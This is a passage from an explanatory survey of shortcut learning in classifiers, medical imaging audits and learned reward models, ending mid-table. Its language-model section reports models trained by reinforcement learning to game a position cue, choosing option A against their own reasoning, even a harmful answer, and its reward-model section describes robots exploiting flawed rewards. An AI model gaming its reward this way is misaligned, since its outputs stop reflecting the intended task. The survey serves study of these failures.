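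An object's size can also make a feature more available. The team drew images of a circle and a square, with each object's colour indicating the label. ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger object, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. This may help explain why image networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

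In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) planted a background cue in more realistic pictures. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained a network to separate waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds had an ocean or a lake behind them, and 95% of the landbirds had a forest. The data set, called Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land.

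The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It reveals failures on small groups that an average hides. For example, only 56 of the training images (1.2%) show waterbirds on land.

The team fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 until it classified every training image correctly, including the minority examples. Its average accuracy on test images, weighted by each group's share of the training data, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, not much better than random guessing.

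Early in training, the network relied on the background even more. After one pass through the training images, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. This fits the theorems in which a network learns a strong, simple cue first. The network may also have called unfamiliar waterbirds landbirds because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the training set.

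Hermann and colleagues varied the Waterbirds background to see what made it an effective cue. They kept the bird in agreement with the label 99% of the time and changed how often the background agreed. As the background became more reliable, ResNet-18 got worse on birds with the wrong background, and the decline was larger than the reliability of the two cues alone would justify. It did better on those pictures when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour. They found similar effects in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

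### When a stronger cue helps

A more reliable cue usually makes the intended rule harder to learn, but Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where it made the rule easier to learn. Each input was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The intended rule was whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 16,384 sequences, then tested the networks on sequences in which the cue was always wrong.

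Each percentage in the next table is the share of 30 runs in which the network got all 2,048 of these test sequences right at some point in training. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which inputs to combine.

| Network | Cue right in 50% of training examples | Cue right in 70% | Cue right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
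| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang call their explanation *shortcut saturation*:

1. The network first learns the cue, which gives the right answer for 90% of the training examples.
2. The loss on those examples falls almost to zero, so they contribute very little to the gradient.
3. The other 10%, which the network still gets wrong, now dominate the gradient.
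4. A network with enough capacity responds by building the intended rule, while a smaller one stays stuck on the cue.

The minority examples come to dominate training in the same way in the two-weight tank detector. In the networks with two layers and two heads, the minority examples ended up producing about 17 times as much gradient as the majority when the cue was right 90% of the time. When it was right 50% of the time, the two sets produced about the same amount. The attention heads' behavior is also consistent with this account. At 90%, the successful runs ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, and the unsuccessful ones with 62%. These are correlations, however, and Chou and Hoang leave direct interventions to future work.

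The cue in the 50% column is right half the time, so it carries no information and can't explain why those networks failed to learn the sum rule in 15,000 passes through the data. Their failure isn't surprising, because knowing any four of the numbers doesn't help predict whether the total is odd or even, so gradient descent gets little signal. When Chou and Hoang made the task easier by using only the numbers 0 to 10, the networks with two layers and two heads learned the rule in all ten runs, even at 50%.

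A strong cue can help a network learn a rule that it would otherwise miss. But in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR problem, the network could learn the rule without the cue, and the cue hindered learning. Most practical tasks are probably closer to the XOR case, at least when people use a pretrained network that already recognises the relevant objects.

A cue that is usually wrong can still help, because a cue that matches the label less often than chance carries information about it. In another version, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the cue was the first number's remainder. The networks with two layers and two heads learned the rule in none of their runs when the cue matched the label a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. They learned it in 90% of runs when the cue matched half the time, and in 93% when it matched only 15% of the time.

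With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached a perfect score at the 90% setting, but 15 of those 21 later went back to following the cue. The advantage of a second layer also didn't hold on every task. On a fourth task, one-layer networks succeeded in up to 50% of runs, while two-layer networks succeeded in at most 27%.

Chou and Hoang suggest that the standard advice to balance the data can be counterproductive. Their results give some reason for caution on tasks like theirs, but they didn't test any balancing methods.

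### Language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, planted a very simple cue. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions, made option A the right answer every time, and trained language models on the questions by reinforcement learning. The problem is the same as with labelled examples, because a model earns the same reward on every training question whether it works out the answer or just chooses A.

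For comparison, they trained other copies on the same questions with the options shuffled, and tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After the biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% right, compared with about 67% after the shuffled training. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right after the biased training and 82% after the shuffled training. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, although their reward was the same.

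The models that switched to A could still do the maths, at least sometimes. On a question about how much more one box of juice cost than another, the model correctly worked out in writing that the difference was $2, which was option D, and then chose A. With Qwen2.5-3B, a strict check that looked for the right number in the reasoning found this mismatch on 19% of the test questions, while another language model, used as a judge, found it on 66%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but after shuffled training the same two measures gave 0% and 6%.

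The order of training probably made the models more likely to rely on the cue. They answered with only a letter in the first stage, gave the answer before the reasoning in the second, and could reason first only in the last. Small models can rarely solve multi-step problems without writing anything down, so for much of the training, choosing A was a much easier way to earn the reward than solving the problem.

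The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after biased training, compared with 27% after shuffled training. The team also asked the models whether to earn money by killing people or through honest work. When killing was option A, the biased model chose it in 84% of 50 samples, compared with 4% for the original model. When killing was option B, the biased model never chose it. This differs clearly from emergent misalignment, in which the content of the answers becomes harmful, because the model had learned to prefer a position that happened to contain a harmful answer.

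Another 200 training steps with shuffled options repaired some models. But Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A, and in two of its three training runs it still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions. One prompt and 50 exam questions are weak evidence of how far such habits spread, but they do show that a model can look repaired on its training task and keep the habit elsewhere.

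Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, used a subtler cue, sentence structure. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, one sentence said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, while facts about genre had a different structure. They then tested the models with some facts written in the structure of another kind.

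The model with 13 billion weights completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar structure and 40% in a foreign one. The figures were 93% and 42% for the model with 1 billion weights, so size made little difference. When the team replaced key words with their opposites but kept the structure, the largest model still got 93% right. Accuracy fell to 13% when they filled the same structure with random words, so structure wasn't enough by itself.

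The drop in performance with a foreign structure is less clearly a mistake than the failures on Waterbirds. The team deliberately made the wording neutral, so only the structure indicated which kind of fact the sentence was about. If the data include both a person's birthplace and their occupation, a model has to use the structure to know which one to give. The result with opposite words is better evidence that the models neglected meaning.

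Shaib and colleagues also looked for this effect in an existing instruction dataset that OLMo-2-7B had trained on, where they hadn't planted it. In sentiment classification, the model's accuracy on reworded prompts was 85% for familiar templates and 48% for the rest. But they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so some of the gap comes from how they sorted the templates. They also found gaps in GPT-4o, but call those results speculative because they don't know what it trained on.

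### What makes a cue win

In most of these experiments, the classifier relied on the cue that was easier to learn, but the teams measured ease differently. Shah and colleagues counted the thresholds a rule needs. Hermann and Lampinen checked what a linear classifier could read from an untrained network, and Hermann and colleagues changed the size of a feature. Each measure works on the data its team designed, but the measures may disagree on a photograph. For example, the forest behind a bird is easy to learn if ease depends on size, because it covers much of the picture, but not if ease depends on the number of thresholds, because no single threshold on brightness will identify it.

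A network can also favor an easy cue over a somewhat more reliable feature. The difference in reliability was 10 percentage points in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment and 5 in Shah and colleagues'. The results differ on whether a network uses only one of the features. The digit networks seemed to ignore the photographs entirely, while Hermann and Lampinen's network shifted gradually from one feature to the other as the easy one became more reliable.

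Many of these networks learned the cue early, and what they did next seems to have depended on the exceptions. The digits had no exceptions, so nothing in the loss pushed those networks towards the photographs. Waterbirds has about 240, few enough for a ResNet-50 to memorise. Chou and Hoang's much smaller transformers had about 1,600 at the 90% setting, and memorising those may have been harder than learning the rule. One would expect this pattern from the theorems of Nagarajan and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues, but nobody designed these experiments to test it. The order of learning may also have lasting effects on what a network represents, since *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) lists it as a source of bias in those representations.

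Pretraining doesn't reliably protect a network from learning a planted cue. The Waterbirds network started from pretrained weights, and several of Mishra and colleagues' models lost a skill they already had. The larger Qwen models resisted the cue, but Llama 3.1-8B didn't, and Shaib and colleagues saw no benefit from size up to 13 billion weights. The evidence on depth is also mixed. Extra layers increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments but helped networks avoid relying on the cue in most of Chou and Hoang's. This may be because Chou and Hoang's intended rule was always right and took several steps to compute, so an extra layer could help, whereas the core feature in Hermann and colleagues' data was simple and wrong 10% of the time.

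### How often would such a cue occur?

Experiments with planted cues can't establish how classifiers behave on ordinary data, because the experimenter decides how easy the cue is, how often it is right and whether it has any exceptions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time partly because A was the right answer to every training question. Mishra and colleagues describe their cue as deliberately strong. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers use partly artificial images, such as a digit paired with a photo, because the features are easier to define. In an ordinary photograph, it may not be clear where one feature ends and another begins, or whether any single cue is as convenient as a digit.

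The texture experiment partly avoids this problem because nobody planted texture in ImageNet. Another test by Sagawa and colleagues also partly avoids it. A network had to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%. However, the team tested for gender because it already suspected gender was a misleading cue, and a data set chosen for that reason can't show how often this failure occurs in data sets in general.

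## Audits of systems trained on real data

Researchers also look for shortcuts in classifiers trained on data where nobody planted a cue. The simplest audit tests the classifier on data from another source, such as a different hospital. If performance falls, the classifier may have relied on a shortcut that doesn't carry over, but the new cases may also be harder or labelled by different standards. A good result doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut may work on both data sets.

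Researchers can also trace which parts of an input drive the output, for example with a saliency map. This can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, as it did with Dietterich's insects, but a highlighted region may contain several features, and the map may not show which of them the classifier uses.

The most convincing way to test whether a cue influences a classifier is to change only that cue and see whether the answer changes. This method requires someone to think of the cue first. Any edit to a picture might also change the answer, so careful teams make similar edits elsewhere for comparison.

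### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. They had 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and in about 1% of the others. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also counted X-rays as positive when a radiologist had called pneumonia only possible.

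The next table gives each network's AUC (area under the curve) on X-rays that were not in its training data. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training X-rays | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
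| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' X-rays reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. A network can raise its score on the pooled test by recognising the hospital, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. A program that ignores the X-ray and ranks all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients therefore has an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861.

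A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But covering the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Using X-rays from only one hospital wouldn't remove the problem either, because within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common.

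To see whether the difference in pneumonia rates increased the network's use of the shortcut, the team drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

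The Indiana result suggests that a stronger cue made the network worse at detecting pneumonia, as well as inflating its test score. The evidence for worse detection is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the two Indiana figures have overlapping confidence intervals. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on only one, so its fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly reflects an inflated pooled score.

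### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly, as the weather did in the tank story. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors to audit them. Their first data set had 408 X-rays with COVID-19, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 without it, from the NIH. The second had 1,596 X-rays with COVID-19 and 96,270 without it, all from one region of Spain.

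Both versions had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from their own data set, but DeGrave and colleagues measured only 0.70 for one and 0.76 for the other on the other data set. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling standards doesn't explain it. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of variants and found that the architecture mattered much less than the data.

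The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left–right markers, arrows and image edges. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. For the uninfected patient, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. For the infected patient, it fell only from nearly 100% to 98.8%. Swapping random patches of the same size hardly ever had as large an effect. The marker therefore strongly influenced the output, although the network clearly used other features of the infected patient's X-ray too.

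Some of the performance that remained on the other data set could also come from shortcuts. Networks could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in both data sets. If either was related to COVID-19 in both data sets, a network using it would pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. That may be right, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining AUC depended on these cues.

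### Ink on the skin

Skin doctors often mark a suspicious mole with purple surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether this ink affected a melanoma classifier trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved as a medical device in Europe. Winkler and colleagues photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, and also cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

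Without ink, the classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles and missed one melanoma. With ink, it caught every melanoma but flagged 58 benign moles. On the cropped pictures, it caught every melanoma and flagged only three benign moles. Its accuracy on benign moles was 84.1% without ink, 45.8% with ink, and 97.2% on the cropped pictures.

Because the same moles appear in all three sets, harder cases can't explain the false alarms. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, since ink raised the scores of both melanomas and benign moles and left their ranking mostly unchanged. Reporting only the AUC would have made the problem look minor. The classifier also did better on the cropped pictures than on the original ones without ink, so something else around the moles may have misled it. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training set.

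### Medical questions answered without the picture

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. This gives them another possible shortcut, because the question alone may contain enough clues to guess the answer.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the pictures and 37.7% without them. Guessing would give 20%. Its score without pictures fell to 20% when the team replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so the original options had apparently helped it. The model may also have seen some of the questions in training, since many such questions are public.

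For another 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the picture for one that matched a different option, and GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as a sign of brittle associations between pictures and answers, though they note that the new pictures may have been harder. But GPT-5 still chose the option that matched the new picture about half the time, whereas a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and got almost all the altered questions wrong.

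Models also differ in how much they rely on the picture. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested four models on 60 Italian medical questions and found that replacing the pictures lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 27.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, without the pictures. This figure understates the pictures' importance, because some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25% on average, a model that scores 60% with pictures and 45% without them keeps 75% of its score but only 57% of its advantage over guessing.

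In another experiment, the team fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion weights on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading models that were given the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed a particular abnormality, then repeated the questions with another patient's X-ray. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, always answered yes and got 47.9% right. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct, but also changed 13.6% when the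 correct answer stayed the same.

Two of the other systems were controls that received no picture. The remaining four changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the right answer reversed, and 18–26% when it didn't, so they used the X-ray. A system that examines every X-ray but often misreads it would produce similar figures, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that a system ignored the X-ray. On 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

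One text-only control answered 91.8% of 452 questions correctly, more than any of the vision-language models that used the X-ray. The abnormality was present in every case, so answering yes each time would have scored 100%.

### A copyright mark and models trained without labels

Classifiers also learn such shortcuts from everyday photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, audited an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. Heatmaps showed that it often recognised horses by a copyright notice in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this notice. Removing it made the classifier fail to detect the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the picture "horse". A deep network pretrained on ImageNet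 and then trained on the same photographs relied mainly on the horses themselves.

This kind of fault can also arise without labels. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) found it in models trained on unlabelled images, either to represent the images as lists of numbers or to detect unusual ones. Developers often build classifiers on such representations. In medical and industrial examples, those classifiers lost significant accuracy after plausible changes in the data. A developer who carefully balances the labelled examples may therefore still inherit a misleading feature from the underlying model.

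### When a cue is a legitimate clue

A doctor may put ink or a ruler beside a mole because it looks dangerous. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions that doctors may outline the more suspicious-looking lesions more often. If so, the ink is evidence about the diagnosis, and a classifier that uses it could be accurate wherever doctors have the same habit. It would still make a poor second opinion, because it would partly repeat the doctor's suspicion. It would be worse for someone photographing a mole at home, where no doctor has marked it.

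Chest drains raise the same problem. Doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so a drain in an X-ray is good evidence that the patient has or had the condition. But as Zech and colleagues point out, an emergency department needs to find patients who haven't been treated yet. A network that relies on drains would miss them, and a test at another hospital might not reveal the fault, because that hospital uses drains too.

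Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. They measured a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for classifiers built on MedCLIP, a vision-language model pretrained on several collections of chest X-rays. It is hard to know how reassuring the smaller gap is, because a program supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax. When the team examined five X-rays that the program had labelled as having no drain, they found drains in three.

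It is harder to tell whether a network uses age as a shortcut than whether it uses ink or drains as one. Glaucoma, an eye disease, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc at the back of the eye. If removing information about age makes a network worse at detecting glaucoma, the network may have been using age as a substitute for the disease, or the removal may have deleted signs of glaucoma that resemble ageing.

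*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing each patient with a healthy person within two years of their age. Age no longer predicts the diagnosis in the paired data, so removing it should hurt performance only if it also removes signs of the disease. On PAPILA, a set of 420 eye photographs, removing age and sex lowered the AUC of three pretrained networks by 0.03 to 0.09. After pairing, there was no detectable drop, although 79 pairs may be too few to reveal a small one. The networks still had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on the paired data, so they had been using real signs of glaucoma along with age.

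Sharma calls the use of age a shortcut because it would cause false alarms for healthy older people. But doctors also consider a patient's age, and a classifier meant to estimate that patient's risk could reasonably do the same. The stronger objection is that PAPILA's healthy volunteers were younger than its patients, so the network learned a link between age and glaucoma that may differ in strength in a clinic. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that forcing a model to ignore a feature can remove legitimate information along with a shortcut.

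Whether a cue is legitimate depends on the intended concept, which the designers may need to state more precisely than "melanoma" or "pneumothorax". If the concept is "untreated pneumothorax", for example, a chest drain is not a legitimate cue, because it is a treatment for the condition.

### Total failure and partial loss

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one collection of photographs at a time. A car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36% when tested on the others. That is a serious loss, but the classifier still did better than chance, so it had learned something about cars that held across collections.

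Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3–15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and an improvement on the old test usually came with a larger one on the new test. Years of tuning to the same benchmarks had evidently produced real progress, although the original scores were too high.

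Larger pretrained models can lose much less accuracy. CLIP, a vision-language model that Radford and colleagues presented in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. Its best version scored 76% on ImageNet, about the same as a standard ResNet-101, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. On ObjectNet's unusual scenes, it scored 72%, while the ResNet scored 33%. Fang and colleagues argued in 2022 that most of this advantage comes from the variety of CLIP's training pictures, and that learning from captions contributes little. More variety would tend to supply minority examples for many cues at once. It protects less against a cue like the chest drain, which accompanies the disease in nearly every hospital's data.

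Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng of Johns Hopkins reviewed 86 image-based diagnostic algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that more than 80% did worse on that data, and 24% did substantially worse. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* gives what seem to be the same figures and defines a substantial loss as more than 10%, so about three quarters of the algorithms had a smaller loss or none.

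Results vary just as widely within a single disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan classifier whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital. It also lists a classifier based on movement and handwriting whose accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language left out of training. Of these results, the 38% is closest to the Pentagon's test in the tank story.

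A classifier can do worse on outside data because its internal test score was inflated, rather than because it learned a shortcut. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a system for 15 eye conditions with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on its internal test, but only 64.7% accuracy on 68 cases in a clinic. Its developers had let photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. When they separated the patients, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.931 to 0.623 even without a change of hospital. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) warns that such contamination and a distribution shift can look alike in the results.

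Partial loss is thus much more common than total failure in the published tests, which supports Branwen's view in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the tank story exaggerates a real problem. Even the COVID-19 detectors, trained on extremely poor data, stayed well above chance. But a classifier can do well on average and still be nearly useless for one group of cases, such as benign moles with ink around them. The reviews also don't show how common shortcuts are, since they cover only systems that somebody chose to test elsewhere, and a shortcut that works in every hospital doesn't lower the score on those tests.

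## Learned reward functions

Developers also train networks whose output goes to another learning system rather than to a person. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a gentle way to feed a patient, so developers ask people to compare examples of behaviour, then train a network to reproduce those comparisons. The network's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. This network is called a *reward model*, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in training chatbots.

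### From comparisons to scores

A labeller sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives the answers scores r_A and r_B. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns these scores into the probability that the labeller prefers A:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as the tank detector, where the margin is now the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's score.

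Training a reward model is supervised classification in which the input is a pair of answers and the label is the preferred one. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the difference between two answers' scores is the same weighted sum of the differences between their features, so the theorems about linear classifiers apply directly. As in other classification tasks, the labels can fit more than one concept. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that each comparison supplies at most one bit of information and allows the model to fit the choice using any feature that accompanied it.

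### Searching for the highest score

Suppose each answer has two scores, one for quality, which the designers care about, and one for a cue such as a confident tone. In the training answers, the cue score is always exactly half the quality score. A reward model that adds the two scores gets 1.5 times the quality score, so it correctly ranks every training pair and every pair held out from the same data.

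Another system produces two answers, one with quality 8 and cue 1, the other with quality 5 and cue 6. The reward model scores them 9 and 11, ranking the worse one higher. Neither answer could have come from the training distribution, where an answer of quality 8 has a cue of 4 and an answer of quality 5 has a cue of 2.5.

Quality plus cue is one of many scores that fit the training pairs. Any score of the form quality + k × cue ranks them all correctly if k is above −2, and if k is above 0.6, it also ranks the worse of the two offered answers higher. With k = 0.5, the better answer scores 8.5 and the worse one 8. But if the other system raises the cue of its worse answer from 6 to 8, that answer scores 9 and wins. For any positive k, a large enough cue outweighs any difference in quality.

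A tank detector that has learned to rely on cloudy weather fails if the tanks happen to appear in sunshine. A reward model can fail without such a coincidence, because its inputs come from a system that searches for high scores. One way to get a high score is to find inputs that the model overrates, so the search itself can cause the distribution shift.

A reward model's rare errors matter more when a system uses its scores to select answers. Suppose the model scores one answer in a thousand far too high and is right about the rest. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs contain such an answer, so the model appears highly accurate in testing. But a system that generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score selects an overrated answer 63% of the time. With 10,000 answers, it almost always does.

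The damage from a flawed reward model is usually measured by *regret*, the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the chosen one. A low test error doesn't limit regret. Suppose all of a robot's possible behaviours have true rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores them all correctly except one, which has a true reward of 0 but a score of 2. If the test data consists of pairs of behaviours, and this one makes up a share p of the behaviours in them, it appears in at most a share 2p of the pairs. The test error therefore approaches zero as p does. A robot that maximises the score still chooses that behaviour, and its regret is as large as possible.

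A robot that maximises a reward model's score will choose the best behaviour if the model's error rate is low enough for the data. If the robot chooses a worse behaviour, the model must have misranked that behaviour and the best one. When every behaviour has a probability of at least p in the data, that pair turns up with a probability of at least 2p², so an error rate below 2p² guarantees zero regret. For 1,000 equally common behaviours, the error rate would have to be below two in a million, and a language model can produce vastly more than 1,000 answers.

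### Robots that maximised the wrong score

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how far a reward model's test accuracy can diverge from the performance of a robot trained on it. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the team used to label 52,326 pairs of recorded movements, ranging from expert to random. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained one robot to maximise the learned score and another to maximise the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs.

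| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned score of first robot | Learned score of second robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The reward models scored the first robots higher than the second, even though the second were much more successful. Reinforcement learning had therefore maximized the reward as intended, and the problem was in the reward itself.

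In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Faster movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, so the reward model had learned a small positive weight on speed. Spinning produced much higher speeds than any in the recordings, so even this small weight resulted in a large score. When the team removed joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model, the robot did far better.

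Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the mistake involved a core feature. Most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so "farther back is better" fitted the data about as well as "closer to the mouth is better". The reward model learned the first rule, and the robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then behind the patient's head.

Missing information caused a different failure. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, and 4.0% when it couldn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food.

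Validation accuracy was a poor guide to which reward model to use. In experiments with imperfect labels, robots trained with some reward models that had 99.5% validation accuracy performed worse than robots trained with models that had 98.5% accuracy and less training data. Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true reward. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels on the training data, but farther from it on the states the robots visited while maximising the learned rewards.

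The team tried to fix this by penalising the robot for leaving the training data, but the robot exploited the penalty too and did even worse.

Tien and colleagues chose tasks that show the failure, so their results can't establish how common it is. But in the main experiment the labels had no mistakes and there was plenty of data, which is more than human labellers usually provide. The robots pursued the reward they were given, unlike agents that learn a different goal from a correct reward.

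### Reward models for language models

Reward models with similar test accuracy can also produce very different results when the learner is a language model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of reward model on pairs of solutions to maths problems. They used each to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model that solved 66.9% of the test problems before this training. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier attempts to make reward models more robust, and CausalRM is the team's own method.

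| Reward model | Test pairs ranked correctly | Problems solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
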